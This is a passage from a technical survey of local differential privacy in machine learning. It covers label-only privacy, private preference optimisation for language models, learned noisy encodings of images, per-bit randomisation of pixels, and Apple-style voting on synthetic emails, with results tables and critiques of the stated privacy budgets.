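Label noise is easier to correct. Let ℓ(y) be the loss the model would incur on a record if its label were y, let y′ be the reported label, and let p be the probability that the report is true. The corrected loss is

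[p·ℓ(y′) − (1−p)·ℓ(opposite of y′)] / (2p−1).

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the device's coin flip. At ε = 1, the corrected loss is 1.58 times the loss on the reported label minus 0.58 times the loss on the opposite one. The minus sign can cause problems because a flexible network may lower the corrected loss indefinitely by increasing its loss on the opposite label for records it has memorised.

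### Protecting only the label

In some applications the collector already knows the features, and only the label is private. For example, an advertiser may know which advert it showed and want to learn who bought the product. The whole privacy budget then goes to the label, and at ε = 1, 73% of yes/no labels stay unchanged.

Qin and Bai's analysis explains why this is so much cheaper than protecting the features. Let η(z) be the probability that a user with features z has the label yes, and let η′(z) be the same probability in the reports. With label flips only,

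η′(z) − ½ = (2p−1)·(η(z) − ½).

At ε = 1 the factor 2p−1 is 0.46, so where 90% of people have the true label yes, about 68% of the reports are yes. Label noise shrinks the gap between the probability of a yes and one half but never changes its sign, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the true ones. Noise on the features breaks this property, because a noisy record could have come from many true records and η′(z) is a weighted average of their probabilities. As ε falls, this average approaches the average over the whole population, and the best prediction becomes the more common label for everyone.

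*Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) instead protects the inputs through a learned encoding and treats the labels as public. Its ε can't be compared with one that protects only the labels.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes methods that improve on plain randomised response by using a prior, a guess at each record's label from its public features. If the prior narrows ten classes to two, the device only has to randomise between those two. At ε = 1, if the true label is one of them, the device reports it 73% of the time instead of 23%. One version trains in stages, using a model trained on the first users' noisy labels to provide the prior for later users. *BlockRR* (2026) unifies several variants of randomised response. For numerical labels, earlier methods sorted the values into bins and randomised the bin. *RPWithPrior* (2026) avoids the rounding error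 of binning by treating the true and reported labels as continuous, and it chooses an interval for the report that maximises the chance of reporting a value near the true label.

### Private preferences for language models

Label privacy suits the human preference data that developers use to fine-tune language models. Each example contains a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. The prompt and responses are often public or written by a model, but a preference on a political or ethical question can reveal the person's views. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies training in which randomised response is applied to each person's choice before the learner receives it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) adds an adversary who tampers with the choices after the randomisation.

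*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of utility on real models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other response. For a given pair of responses, each adjustment step lies along a single line that depends only on the public text. The person's preference affects only the step's size and sign. If the step is ψ under the true preference, it is ψ − 1 under the opposite one, where ψ is between 0 and 1 and grows as the model more strongly favours the wrong response.

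Their baseline flips preferences by randomised response and trains as if the flipped ones were true, which biases the training steps. Their method, PrivDPO, replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε−1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε+1), and with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε−1) otherwise, so the average is exactly ψ. They trained for one pass on 161,000 dialogues from Anthropic. The table shows the share of test pairs in which training moved the model towards the response that people preferred.

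| Model | Flipped labels, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipped labels, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

These are mostly single runs, and the researchers estimate that results vary by about one point between runs, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. The methods differ more in how strongly the model prefers the better response. For Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 1, this margin was 0.109 with flipped labels, 0.316 with PrivDPO and 0.393 without privacy. Flipping weakens the model's preferences far more than it reverses them, as the formula for η′ predicts.

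In PrivDPO, the trainer holds the true preferences and adds the randomness during training, so the method as published doesn't satisfy LDP. A local version is statistically identical to it in a single pass over the data. Each person applies randomised response to their own preference, and the trainer uses the corrected loss from above. The step size is then ψ + 1/(e^ε−1) or ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε−1), with the same probabilities as in PrivDPO. The local version also allows more passes without increasing ε, whereas PrivDPO draws new randomness each time and so adds another ε per pass.

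The ε here covers one preference, so someone who compares 200 pairs at ε = 1 has a total ε of 200 in the worst case.

### Asking users to grade the classifier

When the features need protection too, Qin and Bai have most users test classifiers rather than send their records. A first group sends noisy records in the usual way, and the collector trains many weak classifiers on random subsets of them. Each user in the second, larger group receives one of these classifiers, runs it on their own unaltered record, and checks whether the prediction is right. The device then sends this single yes/no answer by randomised response, using the full budget ε. These users send no features, so the answer reflects the true relationship between features and label.

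The collector corrects the share of "correct" answers for the known flipping rate, as in a yes/no survey, which gives an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy. With n₁ graders, its variance is at most

((e^ε+1)/(e^ε−1))² / (4n₁).

With 60 graders, the standard deviation is at most 0.14 at ε = 1, which is small enough to tell a good classifier from a bad one. At ε = 0.1, it can reach 1.3, even though the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. Each user grades only one classifier, because grading several would mean dividing the privacy budget among them.

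The collector uses the grades in two ways. Model reversal flips every prediction of a classifier whose estimated accuracy is below 50%, so one that is right 35% of the time becomes right 65% of the time. Model averaging then combines the classifiers, weighting each in proportion to how far its estimated accuracy exceeds a cutoff, such as 70%. Classifiers below the cutoff get no weight.

Qin and Bai bound the excess risk, the extra error on clean data compared with the best possible classifier. For a classifier trained on noisy reports it is at most the sum of four terms:

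- its excess risk on the noisy data
- 1.5 times the total variation distance between the true and the noisy features
- the average of |η(z) − η′(z)|
- the average of |η(z) − ½| − |η′(z) − ½|

Only the first term shrinks with more training data, because the others come from the noise. Model reversal replaces the third term, which can be as large as 1, with a second copy of the fourth, which is at most ½. When model averaging uses very many classifiers, the bound depends on how accurate the best ones are.

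The bounds show where the loss comes from but don't predict its size. In Qin and Bai's calculation, the total variation distance approaches 1 as ε falls, which pushes the bound above 1, higher than any classifier's excess risk can be. The guarantee for reversal holds with a probability that depends on the number of graders and the classifier's accuracy, but its formula doesn't include ε, so it leaves out the noise in the grades. For a classifier that is right 40% of the time and has 60 graders, the formula gives a 94% chance of a correct reversal. When the flipped answers are included, the chance is about 76% at ε = 1 and 53% at ε = 0.1.

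Qin and Bai simulated random curves like those a wearable sensor records, split into two nearly equal classes. Each device summarised its curve in four numbers to limit the noise. Of 3,000 users, 500 sent noisy records and 2,500 graded 50 classifiers. Without noise, support vector machines trained on such summaries had an error rate of about 11%. At small ε, a classifier trained on noisy records from all 3,000 users was hardly better than one trained on records from 50, while reversal and averaging both lowered the error substantially. One type of classifier improved most because its error at small ε ranged from 10% to 90% between runs, so reversal could turn many bad classifiers into good ones. Qin and Bai recommend having more users grade classifiers than send records, because extra noisy records help little when ε is small.

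They also tested on two real datasets with eight features each. One has 2,768 people, some with diabetes, and the other has 4,653 employees, some of whom left their company. The table gives error rates, averaged over 500 random splits, for a classifier trained on everyone's noisy records and for reversal with averaging.

| ε | Diabetes, all noisy records | Diabetes, reversal and averaging | Employees, all noisy records | Employees, reversal and averaging |
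|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 34.5% | 43.6% | 34.4% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 23.0% | 29.5% | 29.7% |

At ε = 1 the new method lowers the error on the diabetes data by seven percentage points. But its error barely changes between ε = 1 and ε = 10, and at ε = 5 four methods have the same error of 34.31%. Classifiers that predict the more common label for everyone would produce this pattern, with 34.31% being the share of people with the less common label. If so, reversal and averaging match a constant guess at a smaller ε than the other methods, but they learn almost nothing from the features until ε is far above 10. A collector could find out which label is more common by asking each user one randomised question. The simulations are better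 evidence for the method, because a constant guess there is wrong about half the time.

### Noise on pooled hospital data

Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems*, added noise to the features of patients in an HIV treatment trial and trained models to predict from 23 features whether treatment had failed. They trained on 834 records, half from each outcome, and tested on 428 unaltered ones. Without noise, accuracy was 84.8% for logistic regression, 85.0% for random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 80.8% for naive Bayes, a simpler probabilistic method. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs with Laplace noise. The second column is the ε that the noise would give under the strict local definition.

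| Stated ε | Strict local ε | Logistic regression | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 63.2 ± 8.3 | 57.6 ± 20.3 | 55.1 ± 28.2 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 68.6 ± 2.5 | 58.4 ± 20.0 | 55.5 ± 28.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 74.3 ± 2.2 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 57.3 ± 28.1 |
| 5 | 48 | 80.4 ± 1.3 | 81.2 ± 2.5 | 75.7 ± 10.3 |
| 10 | 96 | 83.6 ± 0.7 | 83.2 ± 1.9 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Random forest gives stable results from a stated ε of 2, while naive Bayes results still vary widely at 5. Mangala and colleagues recommend an ε of at least 5. In the test set, 75.7% of patients had no treatment failure. The first entry for naive Bayes, 55.1 ± 28.2, is what five runs would give if three predicted "no failure" for every patient and two predicted "failure" for every patient. Apparently the model had learned nothing, and the noise determined which of the two answers it gave to all patients.

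The stated ε covers all 23 of a patient's features together, which is a stronger guarantee than the same ε for each feature, but it doesn't cover the outcome. Mangala and colleagues don't describe adding noise to the labels, and they used the true outcomes to balance the training set.

Their Laplace noise also gives weaker privacy than the stated ε implies. They shrank any record whose Euclidean length exceeded 6.47 and set the Laplace scale to 6.47/ε. The scale should instead be based on the sum of absolute changes, which can be √23 times larger. They acknowledge this and put the effective ε at about 4.8 times the stated one. That figure assumes a record changes by at most 6.47, but local differential privacy compares any two records, which can be twice that far apart, so the factor doubles to 9.6. A strict local ε of about 5 therefore corresponds to the table's first row, where all three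 models do worse than always predicting "no failure". With Gaussian noise, for which the researchers say the stated guarantee holds, random forest's accuracy was 54.1 ± 25.5 at ε = 2 and 63.0 ± 20.2 at ε = 10.

The holder of the pooled data added the noise, not the patients' devices, after using all the records to standardise the features and choose the clipping length. Devices could do the same job if those constants were public and fixed in advance, so the accuracies, read at the strict ε, still indicate how much local noise on the features would reduce accuracy. In a hospital, though, this design loses as much accuracy as local privacy would, while patients still have to trust the holder with their raw records. A trusted holder could instead add noise once, during training or to the finished model, and would usually lose less accuracy at the same ε.

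## Shrinking each record before adding noise

A photo in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If a device scales these numbers to between 0 and 1 and adds Laplace noise to all of them for a total ε of 10, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 434. Real photos make up only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of pixel values, so a few dozen numbers can describe one well enough for a classifier. The device can compute this short description, called a code, and add noise to the code instead.

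Clipping limits the noise needed for privacy. If the device scales down any code whose absolute values add up to more than a limit l, any two codes differ by at most 2l in total. Adding Laplace noise of scale 2l/ε to each number then satisfies ε-LDP, however many numbers the code contains. Shorter codes are still less noisy relative to their size, because each extra number adds noise while the limit on the sum stays the same. For a code of d numbers, the Euclidean norm of the noise is typically about 2√(2d)/ε times the largest norm a clipped code can have. At ε = 7, this ratio is 2.3 for 32 numbers and 22 for 3,072.

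### Learning a code that survives the noise

In 2020, *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy*, by Alex Mansbridge and colleagues, introduced a way to learn such a code. The collector trains an encoder, a network that turns a record into a code, on auxiliary data it already holds. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and loan records, the researchers used a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each record from a noisy code. For CIFAR-10, they made two altered copies of each photo, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trained the encoder to give the copies similar codes and different photos different codes. In most runs they also added Laplace noise to the codes during this training, so the encoder learned to place the codes of different records far enough apart to stay distinguishable.

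The collector sends the finished encoder to the users. Each device encodes its own record, clips the code and adds Laplace noise of scale 2l/ε_x. It also randomises the label with a budget ε_y, and the two budgets add up to ε. In most runs the code received 70% of the total. With that split, a total ε of 10 gives the code 7 and the label 3, and the device reports the true label 69% of the time when there are ten classes. At a total ε of 1, it reports the true label only 13% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

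The collector knows how both kinds of noise behave and averages over them when it trains the classifier. Let z̃ be a noisy code, ỹ the label that came with it, and z₁, …, z_M the clean codes of the auxiliary records. Training maximises the probability of the reports, which for each one is

p(ỹ, z̃) = (1/M) · Σ_m Σ_y p(ỹ | y) · p(y | z_m) · p(z̃ | z_m).

The first factor measures how likely the noise was to turn the true label into the reported one, and the last does the same for the auxiliary code z_m. The middle factor is the classifier, which therefore works only on clean codes. To choose settings such as l, the collector asks a separate group of users to run the classifier on their own data and send a randomised report of whether it was right, much as Qin and Bai's graders do.

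Mansbridge and colleagues used codes of 32 numbers for CIFAR-10 and eight for MNIST. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training ε | CIFAR-10, Laplace noise on pixels | CIFAR-10, learned code, clean | CIFAR-10, learned code, private | MNIST, learned code, clean | MNIST, learned code, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 86.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 75.3 | 37.8 | 82.1 | 37.7 |
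| 6 | 9.9 | 73.9 | 27.8 | 72.8 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 43.4 | 15.9 | 61.3 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| No noise | 76.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |

With plain Laplace noise, the classifier does no better than chance at any ε. With the learned code, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between ε = 10 and ε = 6, then drops by 30 points at ε = 4. The standard deviation between runs is also largest at ε = 4, at 11.8 points. At ε = 1 the classifier is nearly useless on both datasets.

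Clean accuracy matters if the collector sends the finished classifier to the devices, where it can run on unaltered photos, and private accuracy matters if the collector wants to classify the noisy reports. Private accuracy is much lower because each prediction relies on a single noisy code, so averaging over many users no longer helps. The test photos in the private columns were sent at 70% of the training ε, so the 45.0% is for photos sent at ε = 7.

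Mansbridge and colleagues estimate that no classifier could exceed about 80.7% accuracy on ten classes at ε = 7, or 14.2% at ε = 0.7. These limits come from the Laplace noise, not from local privacy itself. A device that could recognise the class could send it by randomised response, which would give the right answer 99% of the time at ε = 7 and 18% at ε = 0.7. The collector could use that report only for this classification task, whereas the learned code is meant to serve many tasks.

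### What the auxiliary data contribute

The method assumes that the collector already has unprotected data resembling what it wants to collect. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 37,500 of the 50,000 training photos served as auxiliary data, and only the other 12,500 were treated as private. The encoder also started from ResNet-18, a pretrained image network. The model therefore mainly had to learn from the users which codes go with which class name.

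The auxiliary photos need no labels, and a smaller set can be enough. With 6,000 auxiliary digits instead of 45,000, accuracy on MNIST fell from 86.1% to 81.1% at ε = 10 and from 61.3% to 57.6% at ε = 4. Using a learned encoder matters more than the number of photos. When the researchers instead compressed each digit image to eight numbers with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, accuracy was 86.4% without noise but 17.3% at ε = 10. They attribute the learned encoder's advantage to the noise in its training.

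Mansbridge and colleagues also tested a class that was missing from the auxiliary data. The collector held images from nine classes and had to learn to tell the tenth from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right 82.8% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is not directly comparable with the 15.0%, because the task had only two answers and no label used any of the privacy budget. The pre-trained network had also probably already learned from photos of trucks, the missing class. On MNIST, where the encoder did not have this advantage, accuracy at ε = 1 was 55.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

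The auxiliary data used to train the encoder may be private, such as a hospital's old scans, and the encoder's weights could reveal something about them to every user who receives it. The researchers therefore retrained the encoder with central differential privacy, which protects the people in the auxiliary data, while the local guarantee protects the people who send reports. With a central ε of 1, accuracy on MNIST at a local ε of 10 fell from 86.1% to 72.6%. Accuracy on the loan records, where the auxiliary set was several times larger, fell from 63.7% to 63.2%.

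### Putting less noise where the classifier is sensitive

A classifier is more sensitive to changes in some directions of the code than in others, and noise does no harm in directions that don't affect its output. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, measure on public images how strongly a public classifier's outputs respond to small changes in the code. The device stretches its code along the sensitive directions, shrinks it along the others, clips it and adds equal noise in every direction. The collector then reverses this scaling, which shrinks the noise along the sensitive directions and enlarges it along the rest.

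The stretching depends only on public information, and reversing it is post-processing, so neither step changes ε. But when Ha and colleagues left out either step, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

They tested on CIFAR-10 photos with strongly altered brightness and codes of 64 numbers. Without noise the classifier was right 83.7% of the time, and Laplace noise lowered that to 12.5% at ε = 10. PrivUnit2, a mechanism that sends a random direction leaning towards the true one, did better, and reshaping its noise helped further:

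| ε for the photo | PrivUnit2 | PrivUnit2 with reshaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 37.5% |
| 7.5 | 29.3% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 58.4% |

These are private accuracies. The 49.8% at ε = 7.5 is only slightly above the 45.0% that Mansbridge and colleagues' method reached at ε = 7, though the test photos and code lengths differ. Ha and colleagues trained both the encoder and the classifier on public photos, so their users sent reports only to get predictions, not to train the model.

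They also forecast households' electricity use from the previous 16 days of readings. At ε = 1, reshaping reduced the error with Laplace noise from 8.8 to 0.54 kWh per half-hour, compared with 0.07 without noise. But a rival method's error stayed at about 0.19 for every ε from 0.5 to 5, which suggests that its forecast hardly uses the household's report. If so, reshaping with Laplace noise at ε = 1 did worse than giving every household much the same forecast.

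### Rounding to a public dictionary

A device can also shrink its data by replacing each item with the nearest entry in a public list. *LDP-FEAT* (Pittaluga and Zhuang, 2023) does this for services that use a photo to work out where someone is standing. The phone finds distinctive points in the photo and describes the area around each with 128 numbers, called a descriptor. The server matches the descriptors against a map, but a trained network can also rebuild much of the original photo from them.

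In LDP-FEAT, the phone replaces each descriptor with the nearest of 256,000 dictionary entries and then sends a small set of m entries. The set includes the right one with probability

m·e^ε / (m·e^ε + |K| − m),

where |K| is the size of the dictionary. This is the subset-selection mechanism that Nam and colleagues found to be optimal for simpler problems. The server tries all the entries and keeps those that fit together geometrically. The table gives results for m = 2. The third column is the share of daytime photos that the server located to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees. The last is the similarity between the original photo and an attacker's reconstruction from the reports, on a scale where 1 means identical.

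| ε per descriptor | Chance that the right entry is in the set | Photos located | Similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 42.1% | 0.37 |
| 12 | 56% | 69.5% | 0.47 |
| 14 | 90% | 75.1% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 99% | 75.4% | 0.56 |
| Raw descriptors | – | 84.1% | 0.69 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes between ε = 10 and ε = 12, and the reconstructions improve over the same range. Dictionary size also affects accuracy. At ε = 10, a dictionary of about a million entries lowers the share of located photos to 33.3%, because the right entry is included less often. With 128,000 entries, the share is 39.4%, because rounding loses more detail. If the phone chooses from all possible descriptors, the server locates no photos.

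Performance again depends on public data that resemble the private data. The dictionary behind these results was built from photos of the same city. Replacing it with one built from unrelated scenes lowered the share at ε = 10 from 42.1% to 19.3%.

The ε covers one descriptor but not the position of its point in the photo. A photo with 1,000 descriptors sent at ε = 10 each has a total privacy budget of up to 10,000.

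### Randomising the bits of each pixel

*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) reduces the number of options in each random draw, without using compression or auxiliary data. A colour value has 256 possible levels, and randomised response over all of them at ε = 1 would send the true one about 1% of the time. LDP-Slicing instead writes the value as eight bits and randomises each bit separately. It sends an ordinary-looking image file with as many pixels as the original.

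The device splits the picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels. It then applies a Haar wavelet transform, which separates the average of each 2 × 2 block of pixels from the fine detail within the block, and sets the averages to zero. This removes the broad shapes by which people mostly recognise a picture, but image networks can often work from the edges and texture. Each pixel of the result has 24 bits, eight per channel.

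The device then divides the pixel's budget among the 24 bits. Each bit has a weight W = w·2^(b−1), where b runs from 1 for the lowest bit to 8 for the highest, and w is 4 for brightness and 1 for either colour channel. Cao and colleagues minimise the sum of W divided by the bit's budget, which gives each bit a budget in proportion to √W:

ε_bit = ε · √W / (sum of √W over all 24 bits).

The top brightness bit has √W = √(4·128) ≈ 22.6, and the sum over all bits is about 144.9, so this bit receives 15.6% of the pixel's budget. At ε = 20 that is about 3.1, and randomised response reports the bit correctly 96% of the time. The lowest bit of a colour channel receives only 0.14 and is reported correctly 53% of the time, close to chance.

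Splitting the privacy budget equally gives each bit 0.83, which preserves its true value 70% of the time. The equal split lowered accuracy on AgeDB-30, a face-recognition test with large age gaps between photos of the same person, from 96.7% to 89.8%.

In these tests a model decides whether two photos show the same person, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. LFW, the other test in the table, uses everyday photos of public figures. The last column is ε multiplied by 12,544, the number of pixels in a 112 × 112 photo.

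| ε per pixel | Top brightness bit stays true | AgeDB-30 | LFW | Worst-case ε for the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 50.95% | 52.88% | 12,544 |
| 2.4 | 59% | 54.12% | 53.62% | about 30,000 |
| 5.2 | 69% | 68.89% | 89.31% | about 65,000 |
| 12 | 87% | 93.70% | 99.30% | about 151,000 |
| 20 | 96% | 96.68% | 99.75% | about 251,000 |
| 58 | 99.99% | 97.45% | 99.77% | about 728,000 |
| No privacy | – | 97.88% | 99.77% | – |

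At ε = 20, face recognition accuracy drops by about one percentage point on AgeDB-30 and by almost nothing on LFW. The method takes only 5.5 milliseconds per photo on a laptop chip.

### What the pixel budget protects

By sequential composition, ε = 20 per pixel gives a worst-case total of 12,544 × 20, or about 251,000, for a photo. A bound of e^251,000 on the ratio of two probabilities is too loose to guarantee any privacy in practice. CIFAR-10 photos are smaller, but the same calculation still gives a total of 20,480 for Cao and colleagues' 80.4% accuracy. Mansbridge and colleagues reached 75.9% with ε = 10 for the entire photo and its label. Cao and colleagues also find LDP-Slicing more accurate than DP-SGD, in which a trusted party adds noise to the gradients during training, at every ε up to 12, but ε covers one pixel in LDP-Slicing and a whole photo in DP-SGD.

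The guarantee is weaker than it appears even for a single pixel of the original photo. The formal proof covers pixel values after the pruning step, and Cao and colleagues treat pruning as free because it involves no private randomness. But pruning mixes neighbouring pixels. Take a block with values a, b, c and d. Setting its average to zero replaces a with

a − (a + b + c + d)/4,

and does the same to the other three. If a rises by 4, the first output rises by 3 and each of the others falls by 1. One original pixel therefore affects four outputs, each randomised with its own budget of ε, and composition gives a bound of up to 4ε for that pixel. Cao and colleagues don't make this calculation. At ε = 20 the bound is 80.

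This affects their comparison with DCTDP, an earlier method that adds noise to the frequency components of image blocks. They convert DCTDP's budget to at most 94.5 per pixel and conclude that LDP-Slicing, with a budget of 20, is almost five times stricter. If LDP-Slicing's budget is 80 instead of 20, the two bounds are nearly equal.

Cao and colleagues accept that the composed guarantee for a full image is loose. Their reply is that a face is recognisable through contours and textures that run across many pixels, and that independent noise on every bit breaks up these patterns. They offer several attacks as evidence:

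- An attacker who knows the whole method trains one network to undo the bit flips and another to restore the missing block averages. The researchers judge that the results aren't recognisable faces at medium to low budgets.
- An attacker who has only pairs of original and randomised photos trains a network to reverse the process. It recovers nearly identifiable faces from DCTDP, while reconstructions from LDP-Slicing stay heavily distorted even at ε = 58.
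- An attacker compares a randomised photo with an unprotected photo and guesses whether they show the same person. On LFW this attacker did 4.5 percentage points better than a coin toss, compared with 12.6 points against DCTDP.

The attacks show that simply training a network to reverse the noise works poorly, but the recognition results suggest that some image-level structure survives. Cao and colleagues set a privacy budget for the test photos as well as the training photos, so their model evidently compares two randomised pictures. At ε = 20, it is right 99.75% of the time on LFW. An attacker with an unprotected photo of someone could randomise it with the same public procedure and give it to such a model along with a protected picture. The model should link the two about as reliably as it matches any other pair. The attacker in the experiment had the harder job of matching a randomised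 picture with an unaltered one.

Independent noise averages out across pixels that carry related information. At ε = 5.2, the top brightness bit of one pixel is reported correctly only 69% of the time, but if 25 pixels share the same bit, a majority vote among their reports is right about 98% of the time. Pruning removes much of what neighbouring pixels have in common, but a network can learn to pool edges and textures in a similar way, and must do so to recognise faces in the randomised photos at all. The formal guarantee doesn't prevent this. Cao and colleagues derive an upper bound of ½·tanh(ε/2) on the linking attacker's advantage, but at ε = 20 this is practically 50 percentage points, the most any attacker can gain, and the derivation considers only one pixel.

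### Voting on synthetic text

Compression can go further, reducing each report to a single choice from a list. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a system of this kind. Apple wants realistic emails to improve features such as email summaries, without collecting its users' messages. A language model can write a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, including an invitation to play tennis, without access to users' real ones. Apple turns each synthetic email into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures properties such as topic, language and length. It then sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.

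Each device computes embeddings of a few recent emails, finds the synthetic email closest to them and sends Apple a noisy signal indicating which one it chose. Apple can then estimate which synthetic emails the devices chose most often. It can use these emails as training or test data, or run another round with variations on them, for example replacing tennis with football. In its September 2026 privacy notice, Apple still tells users who share analytics that it may collect aggregate trends about content its AI features process.

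One vote depends on all the emails that the device sampled, so its ε covers them together, however long they are.

If 100,000 devices each vote once at ε = 1, subset selection estimates each candidate's share of the vote with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand. With ten candidates, the average share is 10%, so the collector can rank most of them. With a thousand, the average share is 0.1%, and only candidates with several per cent of the vote stand out from the noise. Apple publishes no ε, number of candidates or accuracy figure for its email system, so outsiders can't tell where it falls between these cases.

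The approach builds on the Private Evolution method. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) describes its usual form, in which a trusted curator holds the real records. The curator counts one vote from each record for its nearest candidate and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. A generator then produces new candidates from the popular ones. It uses only the noisy counts and the old candidates, so this step causes no further privacy loss. In the local version, each device randomises its own vote.

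The method again relies mainly on public data, this time through the language model that writes the candidates. *PrE-Text* (2024) explicitly assumes that a public model has a reasonable chance of producing text similar to the private text. Users' votes can only select the closest candidates. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) adds that the prompts for the language model must not contain any private data, since the noise protects only the votes.

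Votes can also guide training. In PrE-Text, a language model writes a larger dataset using the winning candidates from each round as examples. *POPri* (2025) uses private feedback from devices to fine-tune the language model, then trains a small model for phones on the text that the language model writes. This closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods. Federated learning with differential privacy, in which phones send noisy model updates instead of votes, closed 10%.

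Repeated voting is hard to run on real phones. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* that one well-known version sends thousands of candidate texts to every participating user in each round. Each phone must compare them all with its own text and reply before the next round can start, so tens of rounds can take hours. The paper's alternative needs users in only two short phases. Each phone works out which region of the embedding space its text falls in. Without seeing anyone's text, two servers find the regions that many users share and release a noisy average for each. A model then writes new text from these averages. On four benchmarks, this did about as well as the best method with a trusted curator. The method relies on the two servers not colluding, so it requires more trust than LDP does.

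Bao and colleagues also point out that differential privacy doesn't stop an output from being close to a rare text. A synthetic email may resemble one user's unusual message simply because the language model wrote something similar. Their method therefore adds a separate guarantee that, except with small probability, the output is not close to texts that few users share.

Voting also lets the collector choose the candidates, so a hostile collector could plant some designed to expose a particular person. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, tested this at Meta on a system that adds noise to the pooled votes. They replaced about 1% of the candidates with probes based on a text they already knew, and measured how well the published counts revealed whether that text was among the users' data. Copies and paraphrases in natural language leaked far less than the privacy guarantee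 allows. Random strings that no ordinary text resembles came closest to the limit, probably because almost nobody else votes for them, so the target's vote stands out.

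## Adding noise to the loss function of a multi-user autoencoder

If a model's loss is a polynomial in the model's parameters, the data affect it only through the polynomial's coefficients. Whoever holds the data can add noise to the coefficients once and then minimise the noisy polynomial for as long as they like, since post-processing uses no further privacy budget. *Functional Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) introduced this idea for regression. In August 2025 Habib and colleagues extended it to a multi-user autoencoder with a method called SPOF (Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function), and reported that its accuracy hardly changes with ε.

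### The functional mechanism

In linear regression, a model with weights ω predicts a target y from d features x. Its loss on one record is the squared error, which multiplies out to

y² − 2·Σ_j (y·x_j)·ω_j + Σ_j,l (x_j·x_l)·ω_j·ω_l.

The data holder sums these coefficients over all records and adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each total. Here Δ is twice the largest possible sum of the absolute values of one record's coefficients, because replacing a record removes one set of coefficients and adds another.

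Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single weight and three records, whose (x, y) values are (1, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.5, −1). The total loss is 2.06ω² − 2.34ω + 1.25, so the best weight is 0.57. Their formula gives Δ = 8, so at ε = 1 the noise on each coefficient has a standard deviation of 11.3, which is far too much for three records. The noisy coefficient of ω² has a 39% chance of being negative, in which case the loss has no minimum. They add a post-processing step to repair such losses. With a thousand times as many records of the same kind, the coefficient of ω² would be 2,060, while the standard deviation of the noise would still be 11.3.

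For d features, they scale each record to a length of at most 1 and bound Δ by 2(d+1)², which is 450 for 14 features. This bound is looser than necessary, because the absolute values in such a record add up to at most √d. Δ is therefore also at most 2(1+√d)², which is about 45 for 14 features.

Logistic regression needs an approximation because its loss contains the non-polynomial term log(1+e^z), where z = xᵀω. Zhang and colleagues replace this term with the first terms of its Taylor series around zero, log 2 + z/2 + z²/8. At z = 1 the true value is 1.313 and the polynomial gives 1.318, while at z = 4 the true value is 4.02 and the polynomial gives 4.69. The approximation is therefore accurate while z stays small, and more data doesn't remove the error it causes.

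Zhang and colleagues assume a trusted holder who adds up the coefficients before adding noise. In a local version, each device adds noise to its own coefficients. For linear regression with 14 features, 10,000 records and ε = 1, the noise in each averaged coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.64 in the local version, compared with 0.006 with a trusted holder. The averaged coefficients are at most 2 in absolute value.

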